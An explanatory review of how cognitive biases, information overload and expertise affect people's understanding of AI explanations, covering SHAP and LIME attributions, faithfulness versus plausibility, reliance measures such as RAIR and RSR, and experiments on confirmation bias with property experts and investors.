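# How cognitive biases, information overload and expertise affect the understanding of AI explanations

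## What AI explanations are and how understanding is measured

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI system's output and gives a person some account of why the system produced it. A credit model may list the facts about an applicant that lowered the score, and a medical chatbot may link its answer to a clinical guideline. The field that develops and tests such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Governments and companies have also begun to require explanations. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) cites European Union rules, as well as principles that Google and Meta adopted.

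In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) name three conditions for a successful explanation: the model predicts accurately, the explanation method reflects the model and suits the user's needs, and the user understands the explanation and uses it properly. They add that most research on failed explanations has taken the technical point of view, and very little has looked at the user.

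Cognitive biases, information overload and expertise can all affect how well users understand an AI explanation. Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence in favour of what one already believes. For example, an estate agent who is sure that balconies sell flats may notice the balcony in an explanation and skip the rest. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can process, which worsens their understanding or decisions. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the decision, such as medicine or property prices, while AI expertise is knowledge of how AI models and explanation methods work. Many surgeons, for example, have extensive domain expertise but no AI expertise.

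### The main forms of explanation

Most explanations people meet in practice are local, meaning they explain one output rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. Suppose a model that estimates flat prices predicts 295,000 euros for a ground-floor flat with a balcony.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to that one prediction, such as +15,000 for the balcony and −20,000 for the ground floor. A heatmap shows similar information with colour. If the model also used photographs, the heatmap might colour the living-room window red and the carpet blue. For text, the equivalent is highlighted words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates a limit of these highlights with a fact-checking case. "Rodney", "California" and "USA" are highlighted, but a reader cannot see from this that what mattered was the match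 between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have predicted 271,000 if the flat had no balcony. A similar example is a known case that resembles the present one, such as a ground-floor flat two streets away that sold for 290,000.

Language models have added forms of explanation written in prose. A rationale explains in ordinary language why an answer is right: "The balcony adds value, but buyers in this district pay less for the ground floor." Reasoning text, which researchers often call chain-of-thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer. It might start from the average price, subtract an amount for the floor, add one for the balcony and arrive at 295,000.

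A cited source is a document that the system links to its answer. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for dermatologists that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and displays the passages it found beside its answer.

These forms of explanation are about different things. A feature attribution is a claim about the model. A similar example or a cited source is mainly evidence about the world, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. But an answer may not follow from a source even if the source is genuine and relevant, and Chanda and colleagues warn that a generated answer may not reflect the documents retrieved for it even when the citations look appropriate. Rationales are harder to classify, because a reader can take the same sentence as an argument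 for the answer or as a report of how the model reached it.

### How to read a feature attribution

The two common attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In this case, the payout is the difference between the prediction for this flat and the average prediction, and the players are the facts about the flat. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a similar flat as an example. The figures below are invented.

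The model's average prediction is 300,000. To find out what the balcony contributes, the method calculates what the model would predict if only some of the facts were known, filling in the unknown ones from other flats drawn at random. The predictions average 318,000 with only the balcony known and 283,000 with only the ground floor known. With both known, the prediction is 295,000.

The balcony's contribution therefore depends on when it enters. If it enters first, it moves the figure from 300,000 to 318,000, a rise of 18,000. If it enters after the floor, it moves the figure from 283,000 to 295,000, a rise of 12,000. The Shapley value is the average of the two, +15,000. The ground floor takes off 17,000 when it enters first and 23,000 when it enters second, which averages to −20,000. The contributions then account for the whole gap:

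300,000 + 15,000 − 20,000 = 295,000

In general, v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's Shapley value is the average of v(S with the feature) − v(S) over all the orders in which the features could enter, where S is the set of features that entered before it. The number of possible sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software samples some of them and estimates the rest.

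LIME instead makes many altered copies of the flat, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real flat. The numbers in that formula are the explanation. LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same flat, although Bauer and colleagues think that users who do not know the mathematics will read them in much the same way. Molnar distinguishes them more strictly. LIME's numbers need not add up to the prediction, but because LIME produces a small model of its own, it can support statements about what happens when an input changes, which Shapley values cannot do.

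The SHAP figure means that, compared with the average flat, having a balcony contributed 15,000 to this model's estimate for this flat. People tend to shorten this rather long-winded reading, and the short versions are often wrong.

One of them is "balconies are worth 15,000", which treats a number about the model as a fact about the housing market. The model may be wrong about balconies. Even if it is right, the number depends on which flats the software compares this one with. Suppose it uses only other ground-floor flats, whose predictions average 283,000. The balcony then gets +12,000 and the ground floor gets 0, although the flat, the model and the prediction are unchanged. Molnar shows the same effect with a model that predicts the sex of penguins. One bird looks male on most of its measurements when compared with penguins of all species, but its body weight becomes the main reason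 when it is compared with its own species. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a larger shift, in work on another attribution method where changing the comparison point reversed the sign of most of the numbers.

Specialists make this mistake as well as lay readers. According to *Feature salience* (2026), many developers and users of LIME, SHAP and related methods believe that a heavily weighted feature must be informative about the task itself. The belief is partly justified, because the weights of a model that predicts well are a clue to patterns in the data that a person may not have noticed. Bauer and colleagues see this as a way for people to learn from machines, though such clues still need to be checked against something other than the model.

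The other common mistake is to treat the weights as causes, for example by claiming that the estimate would fall by 15,000 if the flat had no balcony. This claim is false even about the model. If half of all flats have a balcony, the estimate for a ground-floor flat is 283,000 when it is not known whether the flat has one. That is the midpoint between 295,000 with a balcony and 271,000 without. Removing the balcony therefore lowers the estimate by 24,000, as in the counterfactual above.

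It is even less well supported as a claim about the world. The attribution doesn't show that an owner who builds a balcony will get 15,000 more. Balconies may be common in newer buildings, and buyers may be paying for the newness. An input can even be a result of the price. A model that received the agent's commission as an input would give it a large weight, but raising the commission doesn't raise the price of a flat. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) makes this point formally, with a variable that is an effect of the outcome but still gets a nonzero Shapley value.

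*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from blood sugar and from how much carbohydrate the patient has just eaten. Carbohydrate intake gets a negative weight, which a reader could take to mean that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes. In fact, the weight is negative because a large recent meal can account for high blood sugar, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. The numbers are the same under either reading, so only someone who knows how food affects blood sugar will spot the mistake.

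*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small two-input models whose SHAP scores are so misleading that even a careful reader would misunderstand the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Suppose the price model has no data on schools, but a language model explains the price estimate by mentioning the good schools nearby. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An attribution that gives a large weight to the length of the advertisement might be faithful, even though most readers would think it absurd.

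In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also rule out asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because people's ratings measure plausibility, and anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

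*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two usual ways of measuring an explanation's plausibility: comparing the model's highlights with highlights that people made, and asking people directly. Neither method examines the model's computation. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness may be wider for language models, because their training, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), tends to make them produce explanations that favour plausibility over faithfulness.

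Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than require perfect faithfulness. Sun adds utility as a separate quality, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

### Four things a study can measure

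"Understanding" an AI explanation can mean at least four things, and studies that measure different ones can produce opposite results for the same explanation.

The feeling of understanding is the easiest to measure. Participants rate how well they understood the system, how clear it was or how confident they are. Forward simulation is more demanding. Participants see an input, usually with an explanation, and predict the model's output. This tests their mental model, meaning their working beliefs about how the system behaves. Decision accuracy is the share of people's final answers that are right after they have seen the AI's output. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell good AI output from bad and to act on the difference, which means avoiding both overreliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting right output). Reliance here is a behaviour rather than an attitude.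 Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person can distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in three steps. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Researchers using only a questionnaire would therefore have concluded that the explanations helped. The group was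 small, but the design separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer, which many studies do not.

Forward simulation and decision accuracy can also diverge. An estate agent who has learned that the model marks down every ground-floor flat may predict its output very well without knowing whether buyers do the same. Decisions can also improve without any understanding of the model, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with highlighted words and distrust those with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet they would have learned nothing true about how the system works, because every highlight was random. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that people understood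 the model.

People's accuracy is also a poor measure of how they rely on an AI. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without judging any of them.

### Counting appropriate reliance

To separate judgment from luck, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, see the AI's output, and then answer again. They count only the decisions in which exactly one of the two, person or AI, was right at the start. From these they compute two fractions, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

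RAIR = (person wrong at first, AI right, person switches to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases with person wrong at first, AI right)

RSR = (person right at first, AI wrong, person keeps the right answer) ÷ (all cases with person right at first, AI wrong)

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. Suppose an estate agent makes 100 yes-or-no decisions on whether a flat is overpriced, with these invented results:

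| Agent's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 71 |

In 20 cases, the agent was wrong and the AI was right. The agent switched to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so RAIR is 12/20, or 60%. In 10 cases, the agent was right and the AI was wrong. The agent kept the original answer in 4 of them, so RSR is 4/10, or 40%. Switching corrected 12 answers and made 6 right ones wrong, so the agent's score rises by 6, from 65 to 71.

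The AI alone would have scored 75. Schemmer and colleagues say that people have achieved appropriate reliance only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so the agent falls short. With perfect judgment about when to rely on the AI, the agent would have scored 85.

The percentages should also be reported with the counts. If the AI had been right in only 10 of the disagreements and wrong in 20, the same RAIR and RSR would have meant 6 answers gained and 12 lost. Chanda and colleagues, who used the two measures with physicians, describe automation bias as a high RAIR with an RSR close to zero.

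*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists several simpler measures alongside RAIR and RSR. The agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, is 88% here. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer, is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Neither measure shows whether the agent followed the AI at the right moments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against treating agreement alone as a sign of good reliance.

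Even RAIR and RSR leave out the 15 cases in which the agent and the AI were both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because, when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can observe which of the two the person relied on. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it removes cases of false confirmation, in which the AI reinforces a human error by making the same one. Older counting schemes included these cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several schemes, including the traditional one, which counts every acceptance of a wrong AI answer as overreliance. The agent overrelied 21 times under the traditional scheme and 6 times under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme.

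Error recovery, the measure that Cohen and colleagues use, also includes the shared mistakes. It is the share of all the AI's wrong outputs for which the person rejects the output and gives the right answer. The AI was wrong 25 times and the agent ended up right in 4 of those cases, so error recovery is 16%, compared with an RSR of 40%. If the explanations had exposed the AI's bad reasons in 3 of the 15 shared mistakes and the agent had corrected them, error recovery would have risen to 28%, while RSR would have stayed the same. Error recovery also needs no first answer, so researchers can compute it when participants see the AI's output from the start. However, a low figure may mean either that people gave up right answers or that they never had them.

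## What psychology and probability theory predict about readers

People who already agree with an AI have little reason to look for its mistakes. Psychologists studied this tendency long before AI explanations existed. They also found that people overrate how well they understand things, sometimes accept reasons that contain no information, and do worse when they have too much to keep in mind. Some of these findings have much better support than others. Preferring advice that agrees with you can also be reasonable, since agreement between two independent sources is evidence that both are right.

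### How people test and weigh evidence

The classic experiment on confirmation bias used a number puzzle, which involved no strong opinions. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and learned after each set whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

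The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one announced nothing. Nearly all the wrong rules were too narrow. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that the set fitted, and announced that each number is two more than the last. Every set she had tried obeyed her own rule, so none could have shown her that the real rule was wider. She made four wrong announcements, the last three more or less the same rule in different words, before she tried 1-4-9 and found the real rule. The students who were right the first time had tried eight sets on average, while those who were wrong had tried fewer than four. Many more of the successful students' sets also broke the rule they had in mind.

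Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) reports two objections. Wetherick pointed out in 1962 that the numbers a student tries don't show why the student chose them. A student who tries 3-5-7 may hope to confirm "goes up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that trying cases you expect to fit is a reasonable general strategy, and that it failed here because the true rule was wider than the obvious guesses. If the guess had been "increasing numbers" and the true rule "consecutive even numbers", the same strategy would soon have exposed the error. Nickerson grants that the strategy often works but still sees a bias, because people seldom choose a case to prove themselves wrong.

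An estate agent could easily repeat the students' mistake with a price model. An agent who suspects that the model overvalues balconies might check only flats that have one. If those estimates were too high, they would seem to confirm the suspicion, but the model might overestimate the prices of flats without balconies just as much.

Most users of AI explanations, however, have to weigh evidence that the system has chosen for them. Nickerson also describes several experiments on how people weigh evidence they are given. In one, by Darley and Gross, two groups watched the same video of a child taking a test. Those who believed that the child came from a well-off family rated her performance above her grade level, and those who believed that she came from a poor family rated it below. Peterson and DuCharme had people draw 60 coloured chips and judge which of two urns the chips came from. The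 first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other equally strongly, but people still leaned towards the first urn. Ross and colleagues gave people made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the scores were arbitrary, people with high scores rated their own ability higher than people with low scores did.

The most instructive of these experiments used beads. People were trying to work out the mix of colours in a bag, and they grew more confident in their guess after drawing a bead that was equally likely whether the guess was right or wrong. The correct way to weigh an observation D as evidence for a hypothesis H is the likelihood ratio:

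P(D if H is true) ÷ P(D if H is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. According to Nickerson, people often consider only the top half of the fraction, asking whether the observation fits their idea but not whether it would fit the alternative equally well. They can make this mistake even if they have no wish to be right. The psychologist Jonathan Evans thought that people find it hard to think about what would count against an idea, and he noted that telling them to look for such evidence failed more often than it helped.

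Nickerson's review was written before psychologists began repeating classic experiments on a large scale, so it is a good guide to the forms bias might take but a poorer guide to how large or reliable each effect is.

### Overrating one's own understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure Rozenblit and Keil used in 2002 to discover what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They explained in writing, step by step, how four of these worked. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. People claimed to understand less after writing their explanations than before. They judged their knowledge of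 facts, stories and procedures more accurately, a contrast that Mills and Keil (2004) also report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*.

After people try to explain how a zip works, they rate their understanding of it lower. The usual interpretation is that they discover gaps in what they know about zips, but this can be only part of the reason, according to *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023). In its first experiment, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained. In the second, with 327 people, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell, by about half as much. A third experiment gave similar results with topics as different as zips, snow and trade with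 China.

Part of the drop therefore comes from being asked twice, so earlier studies without such a control group will have overstated the effect of explaining. The rest looks more like a general loss of confidence than the discovery of particular gaps. In the second experiment, the drop for the device people had explained was only just significantly larger than in the control group, and only on a one-sided test. People do still overestimate their understanding, but the cause is less clear than the standard account suggests.

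People may be answering an easier question than the one the researcher has in mind. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions. Someone who asks this while trying to connect a phone to a speaker does not want an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a doctor who reports understanding an AI system may mean that its screens are easy to use.

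Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate knowledge they already have. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites them for a further claim, that people overrate what they have learned from an explanation someone else gave them. AI users are in the position of someone watching the video, which is not the situation Rozenblit and Keil measured. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, partly because people may take a shallow explanation for a deep one. This prediction is plausible but needs its own evidence.

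### Reasons without content

If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, an AI explanation could win acceptance while telling the user nothing. The standard citation for this idea is an experiment at a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to make copies in a university library and ask to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The shares who agreed were:

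| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for large favours it worked no better than no reason at all. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people follow a script and agree to a request because it comes with a reason. They start to consider the reason itself when agreeing takes more effort.

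The samples are too small to support firm conclusions, since only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculated that the 33-point gap between giving no reason and giving an empty one has a standard error of 14 points, so it barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. When small and large favours are combined, the gap shrinks to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The evidence that empty reasons work for small favours but not for large ones is even weaker, because the difference between the two effects is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

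Two copier studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original pattern. In another, with 82 people, "because I feel really sick" won more agreement than "because I don't want to wait", which suggests that people were listening to the content. The wording differed from the original, so this was not an exact replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman observes that this is a much weaker claim than the one people usually cite the experiment to support. Daniel Kahneman, for instance, wrote that people accepted almost any request in the form of an explanation, although three-quarters of those who heard the empty reason for a large favour refused.

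The copier experiment is therefore a reason to include empty explanations as a control condition in studies of AI, although it is not good evidence that people will accept them.

### Working memory and prior knowledge

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* put the number of unrelated items that people can repeat back at around seven. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Grouping helps a great deal because a familiar pattern counts as one item. A chess master remembers a castled king as a single pattern, while a beginner has to remember several separate pieces.

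John Sweller built a theory of learning on this limit in the 1980s. The cognitive load of a task is the demand it makes on working memory, and Sweller argued that students who use that capacity to search for a solution have little left for learning the structure of the problem. A common criticism is that researchers often infer the load from the failure it is supposed to explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that differences in people's memory performance under cognitive load predicted the illusion of explanatory depth.

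Information that overloads one reader may be easy for another, and added explanation can hinder readers who don't need it. In *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998), Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainee electricians with circuit diagrams. Inexperienced trainees did better when the diagrams had explanatory text built into them, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone, presumably because the text made them read and match to the diagram what they already knew. Kalyuga and colleagues later named this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

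Applied to AI, it suggests that no single amount of explanation is right for everyone, and that people with the two kinds of expertise need different help. A paragraph on what a SHAP value means might help a surgeon and slow down a data scientist, while a paragraph on tumour biology might do the opposite. These predictions extrapolate from classrooms, where people are trying to learn, to workplaces, where they mostly want to make a decision, so overload from AI explanations needs separate experiments.

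### When it is rational to favour agreement

Suppose an estate agent is 80% sure that a flat is overpriced, and is right in 80% of such cases. An AI that is right 70% of the time gives its own yes-or-no answer. Assume their mistakes are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the agent is.

In 100 such cases, the agent is right 80 times, and the AI is also right in 56 of those. The agent is wrong 20 times, and the AI is also wrong in 6 of those. There are only two possible answers, so when both are wrong, they give the same answer. They therefore agree in 56 + 6 = 62 cases, and the agent is right in 56 of those, or 90%. They disagree in the other 38, and the agent is right in 24 of those, or 63%.

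In general, if p is the person's confidence and r is the adviser's reliability, confidence in the first answer should become:

after agreement: pr ÷ [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

after disagreement: p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

An agent who is 60% sure of an answer should become 78% sure if the AI agrees. If the AI disagrees, the agent's confidence in that answer should drop to 39%, so they should switch and be 61% sure of the new one. Agents should switch when the adviser's reliability is higher than their own confidence. The first agent, who is 80% sure, is therefore right to keep their answer when a 70% reliable adviser disagrees, even though this can look stubborn to an observer.

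People rarely know exactly how reliable an AI is. Suppose the agent thinks an AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). An agent who is 80% sure of an answer should expect a good AI to agree in 74 cases out of 100, because both will be right in 72 and both wrong in 2. A useless AI will agree in 50. After one agreement, the chance that the AI is good is 74 ÷ (74 + 50), or about 60%. After one disagreement, it is 26 ÷ (26 + 50), or about 34%. The agent should now expect the AI's next answer to be right 74% of the time after an agreement and 64% after a disagreement.

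So it can be rational to trust an adviser more because it agreed with you. Nickerson reports the same argument about scientists. In one experiment, scientists judged a fictitious study more harshly when its results contradicted the dominant hypothesis in their field. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom pointed out that these scientists may have believed that surprising results more often come from poor methods. If the scientists were right, some extra suspicion was justified.

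The calculation's two main assumptions often fail. The first is that the AI's answer is independent of the agent's. Suppose that in half of all cases the AI reproduces the agent's answer, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading sales records, and that in the other half it is independent. Agreement should then raise the agent's confidence only from 80% to 84%. The second assumption is that people who feel 80% sure are right 80% of the time. Nickerson cites studies in which lawyers, doctors and engineers were overconfident in their own fields, though some of the overconfidence found in laboratories comes from researchers choosing tricky questions. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, do much better. An agent who feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time will reject an adviser that is right 70% of the time, when it would be better to switch. Such an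 agent overrates their own judgment but may be treating the advice correctly.

### What would show bias

People can prefer advice that matches their own view without having confirmation bias, so experiments in which they rate an AI more highly when it agrees with them are not enough to show the bias. Researchers also need to know each person's first answer and confidence in it, how often the AI is right, and what people have been told about its accuracy.

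Researchers can look for lopsided changes in confidence. Someone who is 80% confident in an answer and consults an adviser who is right 70% of the time should gain 10 percentage points if the adviser agrees and lose 17 if the adviser disagrees. Because agreement is more common, the gains and losses cancel out over many cases, and average confidence in the first answer should stay at 80%. A person who gains 5 points and loses 8 is just cautious about advice, while one who gains 10 and loses 3 is favouring their own answer.

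Another sign is a person trusting an adviser more after it agrees with their pure guesses. Good and useless advisers agree with random guesses equally often, so this agreement isn't evidence of the adviser's quality.

The other signs follow from the older experiments:

- People become more confident because of something that is equally common when the AI is right and when it is wrong, like the worthless bead. An explanation that names an agent's favourite feature is evidence only if correct estimates come with such explanations more often than incorrect ones do.
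- The order of the evidence changes the conclusion. If one 70% adviser agrees and another, independent one disagrees, the agent should end up back at 80% whichever spoke first.
- Confidence stays high after the evidence has gone. An agent who learns that the AI had been looking at a different flat should return to 80%.
- Two people with opposite answers both become more confident after seeing the same AI answer, although both think the AI is better than chance.

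In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) report that job counsellors felt more confident when an explanation matched their own ideas about unemployment, and attribute this to confirmation bias. Whether the extra confidence was unwarranted depends partly on whether predictions with matching explanations were more accurate.

Spending longer on explanations that disagree with you could also reflect either bias or sound reasoning. An agent whose confidence has fallen to 63% has more to gain from checking than one whose confidence has risen to 90%. This sensible habit does mean that mistakes the reader and the AI share get the least attention. In the 100 cases above, an agent who handled every piece of advice perfectly would still be 90% sure and wrong in six, so false confirmation can happen without any bias.

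## Experiments on prior beliefs and first impressions

Researchers have tested in several experiments whether people treat AI output differently when it fits what they already think. Nearly all found that people do, and most called the result confirmation bias. The evidence for that label varies a good deal in strength, because an unbiased person would produce some of the same patterns. Several studies also gave every participant the same kind of advice, so they cannot show what an explanation adds.

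In both of their experiments, Bauer and colleagues compared participants who saw only the AI's predictions with participants who saw the same predictions and a feature attribution. After the AI was removed, all participants worked alone again.

### Lending money with LIME

The 607 laypeople in the first experiment played an investment game. An investor has 10 units of money and sees ten facts about a borrower, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the borrower is. If the investor lends the money, the borrower receives 30 units and can either keep them all or give up 10 so that the investor gets 20 back. The borrowers were real people who had made their choice in an earlier study, and participants earned money according to the results.

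Participants first decided alone about 10 borrowers. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers, with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw LIME values as coloured bars, one for each trait. Finally, everyone decided about the first 10 borrowers again, alone and in a different order. Nobody learned during the game how any decision had turned out.

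Bauer and colleagues inferred these participants' beliefs from their decisions rather than asking about them. They used a regression to estimate how much each trait changes the chance of lending. If people lend less often to competitive borrowers than to otherwise similar ones, competitiveness has a negative weight. The researchers treated a change in a weight between the two rounds without AI as evidence of a changed mental model.

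At the start, participants gave by far the most weight to agreeableness. The LIME bars indicated that agreeableness hardly affected the model's predictions, that competitiveness strongly lowered the predicted chance of repayment, and that patience raised it. While the bars were on the screen, they increased the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%, and reduced the weight on agreeableness by 45%. In the final round, without the bars, the increases were still 149% and 59%, but the weight on agreeableness had returned roughly to its starting level. Participants who had seen only predictions did not change their weights significantly.

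Bauer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of confirmation bias. People strengthened the two beliefs that the explanations supported and kept the one that the explanations contradicted. However, the explanations showed the contradiction as a very short bar and the support as long bars. People may remember long bars better, so the game alone is weak evidence of bias.

Its evidence of harm is stronger. These are the shares of decisions that earned the investor the most:

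| Round | Prediction only | Prediction and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Alone, after | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The AI was right about 69% of the time, so anyone who had followed it on every borrower would have done better than either group. Much of the loss in accuracy came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, participants with explanations refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. Yet 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, almost the same share as among the rest (79.8%).

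These refusals suggest that participants misread the attribution. The prediction already reflects competitiveness. A long negative bar next to a favourable prediction means that the other traits outweighed competitiveness, so someone who refuses to lend because of the bar is counting it twice. Participants were wary of very competitive borrowers before they saw any AI, and the explanations made them warier. In the final round, the group with explanations lent to 44.7% of these borrowers, compared with 54.7% in the group without.

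### Pricing flats with SHAP

For their second experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of almost 14 years' experience. This time they measured beliefs directly. The experts priced four flats that differed in only three ways: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and whether the district had a low, average or high share of Green voters. For each flat, they set a slider for each attribute, from −2,500 to +2,500 euros, to show how much it added to or took off the average listing price of 9,600 euros per square metre. They also rated their confidence in these settings.

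Participants then priced eight other flats. One group had no help, another saw an AI's price predictions, and a third saw the predictions with a SHAP value in euros for each of the three attributes. Afterwards, everyone set the sliders for the original four flats again.

Between the two rounds, the average setting moved by 166 euros in the group without help and by 165 euros in the group that saw only predictions. This is how much answers drift when people are simply asked twice. With explanations, the average setting moved by 299 euros. Bauer and colleagues modelled each new belief as a weighted average:

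new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × SHAP value

The experts who saw explanations gave the SHAP values about 25 percentage points more weight than the other groups did, and their prior beliefs about 25 points less. So even people with long experience of the market changed their beliefs partly to match the model, but only if they could see its attributions.

To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as agreeing with an expert if both gave the attribute the same sign, for example if both thought that a balcony raises the price. Agreement in this sense occurred in about half of cases. A stricter definition, based on how close the two numbers were, gave similar results. The weights that the experts gave to the SHAP values were:

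| Expert's old belief | SHAP value disagreed | SHAP value agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Overall, explanations that agreed with the experts' beliefs had about 50% more influence than those that disagreed. The last column hardly varies, so confidence made little difference when the explanation agreed. The gap for confident beliefs arose because the experts heavily discounted explanations that contradicted them.

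Despite the lower weight, experts whose opinion the explanation contradicted could still move further in euros, on average, than those whose opinion it supported. Suppose the SHAP value for a balcony is +600 euros, and ignore the smaller terms in the regression. An expert who started at +200 would move 180 euros, to about +380. One who started at −200 would move 280 euros, to about +80, which also reverses the original opinion.

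Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed the rules of probability would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their beliefs. This holds if the person knows how reliable the AI is. These experts received no feedback on the AI's accuracy, so one of their few clues was how well its reasons fitted what they knew. It can be rational to trust a source less after it contradicts a confident belief, and the table shows roughly this pattern. It is harder to justify giving agreeing explanations as much weight when a person is confident as when they are unsure, since a confident person should have less to learn from them.

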